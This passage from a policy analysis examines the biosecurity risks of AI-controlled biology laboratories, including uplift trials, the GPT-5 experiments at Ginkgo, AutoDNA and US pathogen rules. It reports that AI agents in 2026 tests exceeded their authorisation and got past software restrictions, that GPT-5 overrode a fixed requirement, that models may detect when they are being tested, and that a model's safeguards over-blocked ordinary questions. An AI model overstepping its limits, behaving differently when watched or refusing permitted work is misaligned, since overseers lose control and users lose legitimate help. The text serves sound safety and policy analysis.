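Another forum commenter thought the hostility to Red Queen Bio was "a bit Copenhagen Ethics". The phrase comes from Jai Dhyani's essay *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), named after the interpretation of quantum physics in which observing a particle changes its state. Dhyani rejects the common belief that anyone who notices or gets involved in a problem is then to blame for it, even if they make it slightly better.

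One of his examples is a New York City programme for homeless people. In 2010 the city, which was already helping as many people as it could, chose participants at random and tracked the applicants who missed out. The Manhattan borough president told it to stop making guinea pigs of its most vulnerable residents. Nobody was worse off, but people were angry because the city had labelled those it couldn't help as a control group.

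The commenter saw the same pattern in the criticism of Rajaniemi and Eroshenko. They could have stayed at HelixNano and said nothing about the danger, but were criticized because they started a company to deal with it and publicly explained why.

This complaint is partly about fairness, but the resulting incentive seems more serious. *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (Rathi, 2026) quotes Elias Kunnas, who says the trap operates wherever action creates liability and inaction doesn't. A biotechnology founder who watched this dispute might reasonably decide to leave safety out of the next launch announcement. Outsiders would then know even less about what private laboratories are doing.

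The comparison with New York is limited, however, because the city's programme did no harm to the people it tracked, whereas Samin claimed that Red Queen Bio might be creating a new danger. If he was right, the company deserved questions about that danger, whatever its stated motives. A reader commenting on Dhyani's essay added that people who profit from a problem may come to want it to continue. Red Queen Bio's market grows with the fear of AI-designed viruses, and its lead investor sells AI models. There is no sign that either has exaggerated the threat, but a safety announcement from them does not prove that the work is safe.

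The commenter was right that risky work is often unannounced. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, and Gounder points out that no law required it to. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complains, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, that institutional review boards didn't stop several American university laboratories from turning bird flu viruses into human ones. A government would not have found any of this work by checking the launch announcements of safety start-ups.

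A rule can avoid most of the unfairness if it is based on what a laboratory does, such as connecting an AI system to certain machines. HelixNano, Ginkgo and Red Queen Bio would then all have to answer the same questions. Public critics will probably keep noticing the companies that publicize their work, and a rule can do little about that.

### Common machines

Red Queen Bio's machines are reportedly ordinary and fairly cheap. Samin took this as confirmation of his fears, but it also supports an argument against him. If 1,000 laboratories own similar machines and each carries the same small risk, closing one reduces the total risk by a tenth of one per cent. Feldman and Feldman similarly argue that the danger in AI-assisted biology lies in a whole collection of tools that work together and that people can easily repurpose, which is hard to address by acting against any single model.

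This is a strong argument against singling out one firm, but a weaker one against a rule for every firm, because more people can misuse a dangerous machine if it is common. The way Red Queen Bio's machines are controlled may also be more unusual than the machines themselves. Thousands of technicians use liquid-handling robots, but far fewer laboratories have a robot that follows instructions in plain English, including instructions written by an AI model. If AI control adds to the danger, a government could regulate the connection between AI models and robots now, while few companies have it and the cost of complying is low.

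Some writers on innovation policy would put controls earlier in the supply chain when equipment is already widespread. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, because an order shows what someone wants and who they are. A supplier can check orders from a thousand laboratories without visiting any of them. The institute counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working on this problem full-time, so the approach has barely been tested.

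The Belfer Center goes further and proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before purchase and tracking of every transfer. The objection to state involvement again has some force here. Licensing benchtop synthesizers may be manageable, but licensing every liquid-handling robot would cover hospitals and food-testing laboratories, and officials would spend most of their time on machines that never posed a threat.

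### Reasons for keeping quiet

A start-up has commercial reasons not to describe its laboratory, because its choice of targets, the arrangement of its machines and the software that runs them may be most of what it has to sell. It also has security reasons, since a public account of which machines are on a network and how they receive instructions would be useful to a hacker.

Many scientists who want more caution also favour some secrecy. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers, in a paper published in *Science* in February, endorsed limits on public access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data. One of them, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, said legitimate researchers should have the data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". By that standard, a biodefence company would be irresponsible to publish its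 map of AI-enabled threats.

Buterin, whose ideas inspired the company, by contrast describes the biotechnology industry's resistance to public scrutiny as a mild but harmful form of centralised control. He and Pannu are both partly right, because companies can disclose information to some people without telling everyone.

Competitors and attackers can read a public statement, whereas a confidential disclosure to a regulator reaches only a few officials, who can have a legal duty to protect the information and the power to act on it. The *Science* paper cites a working example from health research, where governments let scientists study sensitive personal records under controlled access without publishing them.

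The objection justifies Red Queen Bio's silence on only some of Samin's questions. The most important question is whether OpenAI's models can send instructions to the company's machines. A yes-or-no answer seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret, so the company has no good reason to withhold it. The company could also say whether it has equipment capable of producing viruses, since its defenders say such equipment is normal. Its answers about which viruses it might design and how it secures its network belong in a confidential file.

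Confidential disclosure would also leave outsiders depending on the regulator, whose competence is open to doubt. Samin would still not know what is in the laboratory. The regulator could publish its conclusions without the details, for example by confirming that a person must approve each run of a particular machine. The public would then have more than the company's word to rely on, though this would not satisfy people who distrust the agency as much as they distrust the company.

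### The cost of delay

Rules can cause deaths by delaying medicines that would have saved lives. Buterin says the harm from delaying technology is hard to overstate. Drug development was becoming harder before anyone proposed rules for AI-run laboratories. The Belfer Center reports that between 1950 and 2012 the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, which amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall over the period. If AI and automation can reverse part of this decline, slowing them down would mean fewer new drugs for the same spending.

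Several writers have argued against particular rules. *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* (Marrogi, 2026) responds to the June open letter in favour of compulsory DNA screening. Marrogi, a medical student who has worked in biological engineering, thinks AI companies are pushing legislation that would harm the biotechnology industry and help China. An anonymous biologist is harsher in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's newsletter. The biologist argues that all technology is dual use, so anyone who wants strong regulation has to show that a particular technology's harm is unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist also complains that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, at its release, blocked questions about undergraduate coursework and personal health, and recalls that the United States once controlled cryptography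 as a munition.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed early proposals for AI rules in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson on the Risks of Premature Regulation* (2024) and argued that a ban on open-source language models would have stifled innovation without addressing the main biosecurity concerns. It relied partly on a now dated finding that GPT-4 gave people at most mild uplift. But according to Robert Wiblin's summary of a more recent interview, Moulange argues that AI has already crossed critical thresholds in biology. His conclusion is only partly a case for restriction, because he also thinks governments and funders have invested too little in defensive technology.

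Whether a rule that delays a treatment saves lives overall can depend on how likely the laboratory is to cause a pandemic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year. The expected benefit is 5,000 lives a year, so a rule that delays the treatment by one week would result in about 96 more deaths. Suppose the company's laboratory also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and the rule halves that chance. The rule then saves 100 lives a year on average and makes up for the delay in about a year. If the chance of a pandemic is only 1 in 10 million, the rule saves one life a year on average and takes almost a century to make up for the delay.

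Supporters of regulation generally accept that it has to be narrow. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wants rules tailored to pathogens that could cause a global mass-casualty event. It also wants to extend federal oversight of dual-use research to private companies. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the voluntary 2010 US guidance on DNA orders was meant to preserve legitimate access as well as reduce risk. Christine Wormuth, who leads NTI, says compulsory DNA screening would not slow scientific progress at all. That is probably too strong, because Gammack, who also supports screening, says screening delays some orders.

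The lack of clear rules also causes problems. NTI's *Risky Business* describes current US oversight as fragmented, leaving gaps that adversaries can exploit and burdening innovators. A company trying to work out which of several overlapping policies applies to it might prefer one clear law. As for China, a pandemic that began there or in the US would reach the other country. Wormuth notes that the US Treasury secretary has said the two governments will start talking about AI safety, including how to keep terrorists from misusing AI.

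The anonymous biologist also argues that medical progress depends mainly on slow biological experiments, which smarter AI can't replace with reasoning. If that is right, limits on what a chatbot will discuss may do less harm than the biologist fears, while limits that delay experiments could do more. Requiring an official to approve every experiment would nearly halt work in a laboratory as fast as Ginkgo's, but a company could keep its robots running while it prepared an annual description of its AI connections for a regulator.

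## How much risk AI control adds to a biology laboratory

Whether oversight is justified depends partly on how much more dangerous a laboratory becomes when an AI system can run it. Nobody has measured this directly, but there is some indirect evidence. Researchers have tested how much chatbots help beginners with laboratory work, and several groups have let AI systems run harmless experiments.

AI control could add danger in three ways:

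- **Misuse.** A person who wants to do harm uses the AI system to plan or carry out work that they could not have managed alone.
- **Error.** The AI system tries to do what someone asked, gets it wrong, and the machines carry out the mistake.
- **Unauthorised action.** The AI system does something that nobody permitted, such as running an experiment outside its task.

A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about the others. Customer verification might keep a terrorist out of a cloud laboratory, but it won't catch an arithmetic error made by an AI system that an honest company uses. Most of the research so far is about misuse, and most of the participants never used an automated laboratory.

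### Whether lack of skill still stops people

Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the example of measuring out exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it, a skill that textbooks can't teach. People who doubt that AI makes biological attacks much easier often cite the need for tacit knowledge, because an untrained person still has to carry out a chatbot's instructions by hand.

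Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the barrier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus to carry genes into cells, and it isn't known to cause disease.

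Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 people could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

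Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the result by how many people finished the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished them.

This is weaker evidence against AI uplift than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

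The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks. Their best estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They did not plan this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

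AI seems to have helped people keep human cells alive. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The AI group asked for materials sooner but didn't ask for the right ones more often, because the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in AI, while the internet group grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

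Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, beginners with AI also outperformed experts who had only the internet. The AI models working alone often did better than the beginners who used them.

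That last result matters for automated laboratories because a beginner at a bench can fail through clumsiness, or by asking the AI the wrong question and not recognising a bad answer. An AI system that sends its instructions straight to a robot might avoid both problems. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to AI systems connected to tools that automate laboratory work. The best evidence that AI adds little therefore does not cover this arrangement, which is the one that worries Samin.

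This knowledge may also be less tacit than it seems. SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit, wrote a set of troubleshooting questions meant to draw on hands-on experience in virology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who tried them. SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience. If he is right, part of what looks like manual skill is memory for facts, which AI models have. However, nearly all of Hong's participants failed to finish even though o3 was among the models they could use.

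Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people than about beginners. Google and Anthropic have both asked experts to seek their models' help with biological threats, and the models generally sped up people who already knew the subject and confused those who didn't. A trained virologist can do laboratory work without a robot but might still want one to make more attempts, since an automated laboratory can test in a week what would take one person months.

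People trained in biology have rarely used their skills to carry out attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, which makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge has been stopping people.

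AI control probably adds the most risk when the user knows enough biology to judge an AI system's answers but lacks the equipment or practice to act on them. How much it adds then depends on how much of the practical work the machines can do.

### How much work the machines take over

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives the fullest account of an AI-operated biology laboratory. It describes the project by OpenAI and Ginkgo to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply from a mixture of bacterial cell extract, DNA and many other ingredients. GPT-5 decided what went into each mixture. Software checked that the machines could carry out the design, robots mixed the samples and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round.

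The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months, and about 36,000 in the whole project. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40%, from the previous published record of $698 a gram to $422. It also produced 27% more protein from the same volume. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory had set that record, told Scientific American that this was "a pretty big deal".

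People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol the machines followed, and GPT-5 filled in ingredients and amounts within limits the staff had set. The staff also loaded the supplies, prepared the cell extract and reformulated ingredients that the robots were dispensing unevenly. Before the fourth round, they improved the extract and the DNA, gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools, and showed it the paper that reported the previous record. The results then improved sharply, but because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

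Transformer describes making proteins as still too complex to automate fully, and the Ginkgo project partly supports this. Robots did the repetitive mixing and measuring, while trained people made the difficult ingredients.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a more recent system in which AI agents have a wider role. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA and described it in *Nature*. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agents plan the experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In demonstrations, AutoDNA improved a method of making DNA, stored a digital message in DNA, and read the message back.

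AutoDNA has worked only with DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared its reagents, restocked it, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner concludes that the *Nature* paper does not establish that a beginner could do dangerous work with such a system, or measure how much the system would help a beginner.

He also notes that AutoDNA still depends on human expertise, but that the person who makes the request doesn't have to supply it. At Ginkgo, too, the expertise comes from the staff who keep the laboratory running. Someone who wants to build an automated laboratory in secret therefore faces almost as high a skill barrier as ever, because they would have to recruit such staff or learn their skills. But a customer of an existing laboratory could rely on the staff's skill without having any.

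The staff who supply the skill might also notice that something is wrong. When Ginkgo's employees reformulate an ingredient or load a plate, they have a chance to ask what it is for. Better automation will make a laboratory easier for an untrained customer to use, but it will also reduce the need for these staff, leaving fewer people to see what the customer is doing.

Machines may also do the work less well than people. In OpenAI's project with Red Queen Bio, the robot's yields were about ten times lower than the scientists'. A loss of that size may not matter to someone who only wants to compare two methods, but it could matter a lot in a long series of steps, because losses multiply. If a machine got a tenth of a skilled person's yield at each of three steps, its final yield would be a thousandth of that person's.

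AI can also help design an organism without controlling any machines. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, have reported using AI to design 16 working phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The work tests whether AI can write the genetic sequence of a simple virus, not whether it can run the laboratory that makes one. Someone with a system that could do both would need less help from other people than anyone in these experiments did.

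### Mistakes

Few of GPT-5's mistakes reached Ginkgo's machines. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates of mixtures that GPT-5 designed over the six rounds, less than 1%. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the mixtures came out larger than the limit. In the other, a unit conversion error left every test mixture containing only two sugars.

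The error rate was this low partly because software had already rejected other faulty designs. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed, knowing that some would fail the check. The figure of less than 1% therefore describes GPT-5 and the checking software together, and a laboratory that connected a model to its machines without such software should expect a higher error rate.

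AI control can also reduce errors. In early entries in its laboratory notebook, GPT-5 flagged high variation between samples that should have been identical, above 40% on some plates. After Ginkgo's staff changed the ingredients causing trouble, typical variation fell to 17%.

Some faults are harder to catch from data alone. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, lists contamination, sample mix-ups and failures that give no warning. A technician may notice that a liquid is cloudy when it should be clear, but an AI system that receives only a table of protein measurements cannot see this.

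The conclusions drawn from automated experiments can also be wrong. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, an automated laboratory that develops new materials. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed. In biology, a similar misreading might lead people to treat a harmful sample as harmless.

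However, mistakes like GPT-5's seem unlikely to create a pathogen, since most of the beginners in Hong's trial spent eight weeks trying to make a harmless virus and failed. Two other possibilities seem more realistic. A mix-up could expose people to dangerous material that a laboratory already has. Or the AI system may succeed at a badly chosen task, for example by improving one property of a virus while also changing another that nobody thought to measure.

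The risk that AI control adds depends on what materials the laboratory holds. If Red Queen Bio's account of its materials is right, AI errors there would mostly waste time and reagents. The same AI system with the same error rate would be a serious concern in a laboratory that studies live bird flu.

### Agents that exceed their authority

In several tests during 2026, AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. The best-known cases came from tests of hacking ability that involved no laboratory machines, but they are relevant because the machines in an automated laboratory take their instructions from computers. If agents can get past software restrictions elsewhere, a laboratory should not rely on software restrictions alone.

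GPT-5's oversized mixtures at Ginkgo are a very mild example of something similar. GPT-5 overrode one of the project's fixed requirements to make room for more ingredients. The requirement held only where the checking software enforced it. The software did not cover this case, and the team discovered the gap after the machines had run the plate. Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that when GPT-5 received new ingredients "it tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could". A careless student might have done the same, and there is no reason to see anything sinister in it.

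GPT-5 was also limited to the materials Ginkgo had in stock. It suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, and people decided which to buy. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale anywhere, so it went without them. An agent with a purchasing account would have faced one fewer human check. An AI system's ability to order materials may therefore deserve more attention than its ability to mix them.

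Companies also have good scientific reasons to loosen the limits over time. GPT-5 had no internet access in the first three rounds. From the fourth round on, it had the internet, a computer and access to the code that checked its designs, and its results improved. An agent that can read that code will break fewer rules by accident, but it will also more easily find what the rules leave out.

Even so, an agent that strayed from its task in a laboratory like Ginkgo's would most likely spoil some plates. To cause serious harm, it would need suitable materials, machines that could do every step, and a reason to take those steps. The hacking tests are evidence that agents sometimes have such a reason, but only in the sense that breaking a rule helped them with a task. The tests provide no evidence about the materials or the machines, both of which were limited in the laboratories described so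 far.

### What harmless demonstrations leave open

Neither supporters nor critics of these projects can draw a strong argument from the experiments. Supporters can say that an AI system ran thousands of tests and nobody was hurt, while critics can say that the same robots could have been working on something worse. Some basic probability helps explain why both arguments are weak.

A result counts as evidence of danger only to the extent that it was more likely in a dangerous laboratory than in a safe one. In symbols:

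*odds of danger after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if dangerous ÷ chance of the result if safe)*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a laboratory's safeguards are badly inadequate. The laboratory then uses AI to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. It would probably have managed this whether its safeguards were good or bad, so the odds stay at about 1 to 9. The demonstration shows that the machines work, but it doesn't test whether the laboratory would refuse a dangerous request, because nobody made one.

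A long safe record doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low either. If something has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. If none of Ginkgo's 480 plates caused harm, the chance of harm per plate is probably below 1 in 160, but that limit is far too high to be reassuring about a catastrophe. The rough threshold for $1 million inspections to be worth their cost is a yearly pandemic risk of 1 in 5 million. Showing from the record alone that the risk is below that threshold would take about 15 million years of laboratory operation without a pandemic.

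The record is also poor evidence of safety because GPT-5 worked with harmless ingredients, which couldn't have hurt anyone however badly it behaved. The same limitation weakens the critics' case. Handling a dangerous pathogen also involves living cells, containment and longer procedures, and none of the AI systems described here has shown that it can manage those.

Harmless demonstrations give some information about capability. A robot that can't measure small volumes accurately is useless to anyone, including an attacker, and each successful demonstration suggests that the need for hands-on skill is a slightly weaker barrier to misuse. AutoDNA's agents coordinated several instruments from a typed request, which makes it more plausible that a future system could do so for a harder task.

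### A test of the complete system

AutoDNA simulates the instrument code before it runs an experiment. Turner explains that this can catch mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in the instrument, but it does not assess whether the experiment should happen. He quotes a commentary in which James Zou writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". In *Nature*'s news coverage, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that people who set up such a system can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan that included human authorisation.

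Turner wants researchers to test what users can do with the whole system, meaning the AI, the machines and any screening between them. The test should include requests for risky or prohibited experiments, to find out whether the screening catches them before anything runs. It should also involve AI agents that take actions, because a test of written answers can't show what happens when the answers control a machine.

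Such a study would need a separate part for each of the three risks.

A study of misuse could repeat Hong's trial with one more group. Some beginners would have the internet, some would have AI advice, and the new group would have an AI system that operates an automated laboratory. All of them would try to make the same harmless product, chosen because it requires the same general skills as more dangerous work. The researchers would have to record every time staff stepped in, because an expert's unrecorded help with a failed run would make the AI system look more capable than it is.

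A small trial could test the most worrying version of the claim, that automation removes the need for skill, though it could not rule out a modest effect. If automation does remove that need, the success rate should much more than double from the 6.6% in Hong's internet group. A jump to 50% would probably show up with about 20 people in each group. To have a good chance of detecting only a doubling, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong had.

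The test of screening could be even smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-protected laboratory rejects 95% of prohibited requests and a badly protected one rejects half. Researchers submit ten varied prohibited requests, with the machines disconnected for safety, and the laboratory rejects all ten. The chance of that is about 60% for the well-protected laboratory and 0.1% for the other. Someone who initially put the chance that the laboratory was badly protected at 1 in 10 should now put it at about 1 in 5,500. The researchers would learn far more about the safeguards from these ten requests than from thousands of successful protein experiments. They would also have to submit legitimate requests, because a laboratory that rejects every request would pass the first test too.

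Researchers could study errors by planting faults, such as a swapped label or a failed measurement, and counting how many the system notices before it acts on them. To study unauthorised action, they could give an agent a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, put a decoy machine or a fake purchasing account within its reach, and see whether it uses them.

Transformer reports that AI models seem increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Hiding the test inside weeks of routine work would help, but the researchers could never be sure that the model hadn't noticed it.

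Money and incentives are the other obstacle. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and Transformer doubts that companies racing each other will run them carefully enough to learn much. A company that tests its own laboratory also has little to gain from publishing a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund Hong's trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over its design or conduct. A trial of a complete laboratory would need similar independence and a company willing to let outsiders try to misuse its machines.

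## What existing rules on pathogens and risky research cover

A private company in the United States can do a lot of biology without prior federal review. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the country has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins. Most other federal rules on risky biology are conditions of research funding, so a company that takes no such funding doesn't have to follow them.

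A company's duties therefore depend mainly on which biological materials it stores and who funds it, and whether an AI system operates its equipment makes almost no difference.

### The Select Agent Program

The government keeps a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program that regulates them. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register first, whatever the purpose of the work and whoever pays for it. For some viruses, the list also covers genetic material that could produce the infectious virus, so a company may have to register before it has the virus itself.

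To register, a company must name an official responsible for compliance, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit the laboratory and may return without notice. A registration lasts at most three years. The company must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and it must get federal approval before a few kinds of experiment, such as deliberately making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors rely on.

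The statute set maximum civil fines of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the government has since raised both for inflation. Someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. Officials can also suspend or revoke a registration, which stops the work.

The select agent rules are enforceable against private companies, but they cover only agents on a government list. The list includes certain laboratory-made hybrids of the COVID-19 virus, but not the COVID-19 virus itself or ordinary seasonal flu. A new virus designed by AI might be more dangerous than many select agents and still need no registration until officials added it.

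The access rules are also designed for work done by people. Someone has access to a select agent if they can carry, use or manipulate it. A technician at the bench clearly has access, but it is less clear whether a customer who sends instructions to a robot from another city does. The FBI also can't run a background check on an AI system. An inspector might well object to a laboratory that let a chatbot direct work on Ebola, but would have to rely on security rules that weren't designed for that situation.

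The government doesn't publish the names of registered laboratories, so an outsider such as Samin can't check whether Red Queen Bio is registered. If the company never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens, as it says, it probably has no reason to register.

### The NIH Guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, introduced its rules on genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago. The current version, the NIH Guidelines, covers DNA and RNA that people have joined together or synthesized, and the cells and viruses that contain them. The rules apply to a large part of modern biology.

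An institution that receives any NIH support for this kind of research must follow the Guidelines in all its research of this kind, including projects that investors pay for. NIH defines an institution as any public or private entity, so the rule can cover companies.

The main safeguard is the institutional biosafety committee, which each institution sets up to review experiments and check that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, institutions must post the minutes of any committee meeting held since June 2025 on a public website, after removing whatever they are allowed to withhold. If the Guidelines had applied to Red Queen Bio, Samin might have found answers to some of his questions in those minutes.

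If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can cut off its funding for this type of research or require NIH approval before any such project goes ahead. It can't fine a company that never took the funding.

The Guidelines cover engineered viruses but may not cover a laboratory that grows a natural virus without altering it. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would close this gap by covering all research with biological hazards to people at any institution that receives any NIH funding. Institutions would give a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years, and post all their incident reports online (NIH 2026, table of changes). Committees could delegate the review of some lower-risk work to one or more of their members.

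The proposal would still not apply to a company without NIH funding. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH asked the public how to encourage "voluntary compliance" at institutions it doesn't fund. Comments closed on 19 October. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still showed the proposal as under consideration in late November.

### The 2026 research policy

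The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, starts from whether an experiment could make a pathogen more dangerous, unlike the select agent list and the NIH Guidelines. It replaces a 2024 policy and relies on a judgement about risk instead of a list of agents.

Under the policy, dangerous gain-of-function research is work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

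- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting protective immunity, or making a vaccine less effective
- making the agent resist treatments or preventive drugs, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

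The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This second condition excludes much of the research that the broad definition of a biological agent would otherwise cover. The definition includes microorganisms that harm any living organism, which, read literally, might include a phage. But changing which bacteria a phage infects would rarely endanger a health system.

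A substantial risk of any of the seven outcomes is enough, even if the scientist doesn't intend it. An AI system's accidental change to a virus can therefore count.

Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research only after a review. This category covers work that experts think has a non-trivial chance of producing one of the outcomes and the societal harm. The lead scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write a risk assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A new federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their proposals raise no such concern.

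If funded work turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist has to stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

Careful experts could still disagree about what counts as a substantial risk or a significant consequence, so RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria. A list is easier to follow than a judgement, but it doesn't cover anything new. The United States currently uses a list for the rule with criminal penalties and a judgement for the rule that depends on funding.

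### Work that begins on a computer

The policy treats in silico research (research done on a computer) separately. Someone can build a model, write software or even design a new form of biological agent without breaking the policy, as long as the work stays purely computational. The exception is work involving an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country the US government considers a threat.

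The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on the computer work, if the result would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. It therefore doesn't cover a scientist who only asks an AI system to design a more transmissible virus and keeps the file, but it can cover a proposal to make that virus with federal money.

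The exemption protects software that people also use to develop vaccines, but it leaves out the stage at which an AI system might contribute most. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous projects. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments.

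An automated laboratory makes the boundary between design and experiment harder to police. In a conventional project, a person reads the computer's design before deciding whether to make it, and can check then whether the policy applies. When an AI system sends its designs straight to the machines, the policy still applies, but a person has to notice that it does, and may have only seconds to do so before the experiment begins.

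Reviewing the original proposal may not help much either. Nobody could have listed Ginkgo's experiments in a grant application, because GPT-5 chose them as the results came in. The policy does require scientists to keep evaluating their work. In a laboratory like Ginkgo's, that would mean setting limits for the AI system in advance and having software stop anything outside them. The policy doesn't require that software, although an agency could ask for it in its own guidance.

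That guidance is still pending. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days to issue it, a deadline that passed on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's list included none from NIH. According to the list, research that NIH had already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function remained paused.

### What the White House ordered for private research

The 2026 policy came out of Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. Section 5 of the order concerns research without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies had not covered such research.

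Trump gave the director of OSTP 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money. The strategy also had to cover other life-science research that could cause significant harm to society, and to bring DNA screening to privately funded laboratories. Where officials lacked the legal power to do so, they had to send the president a proposal for legislation by the same date.

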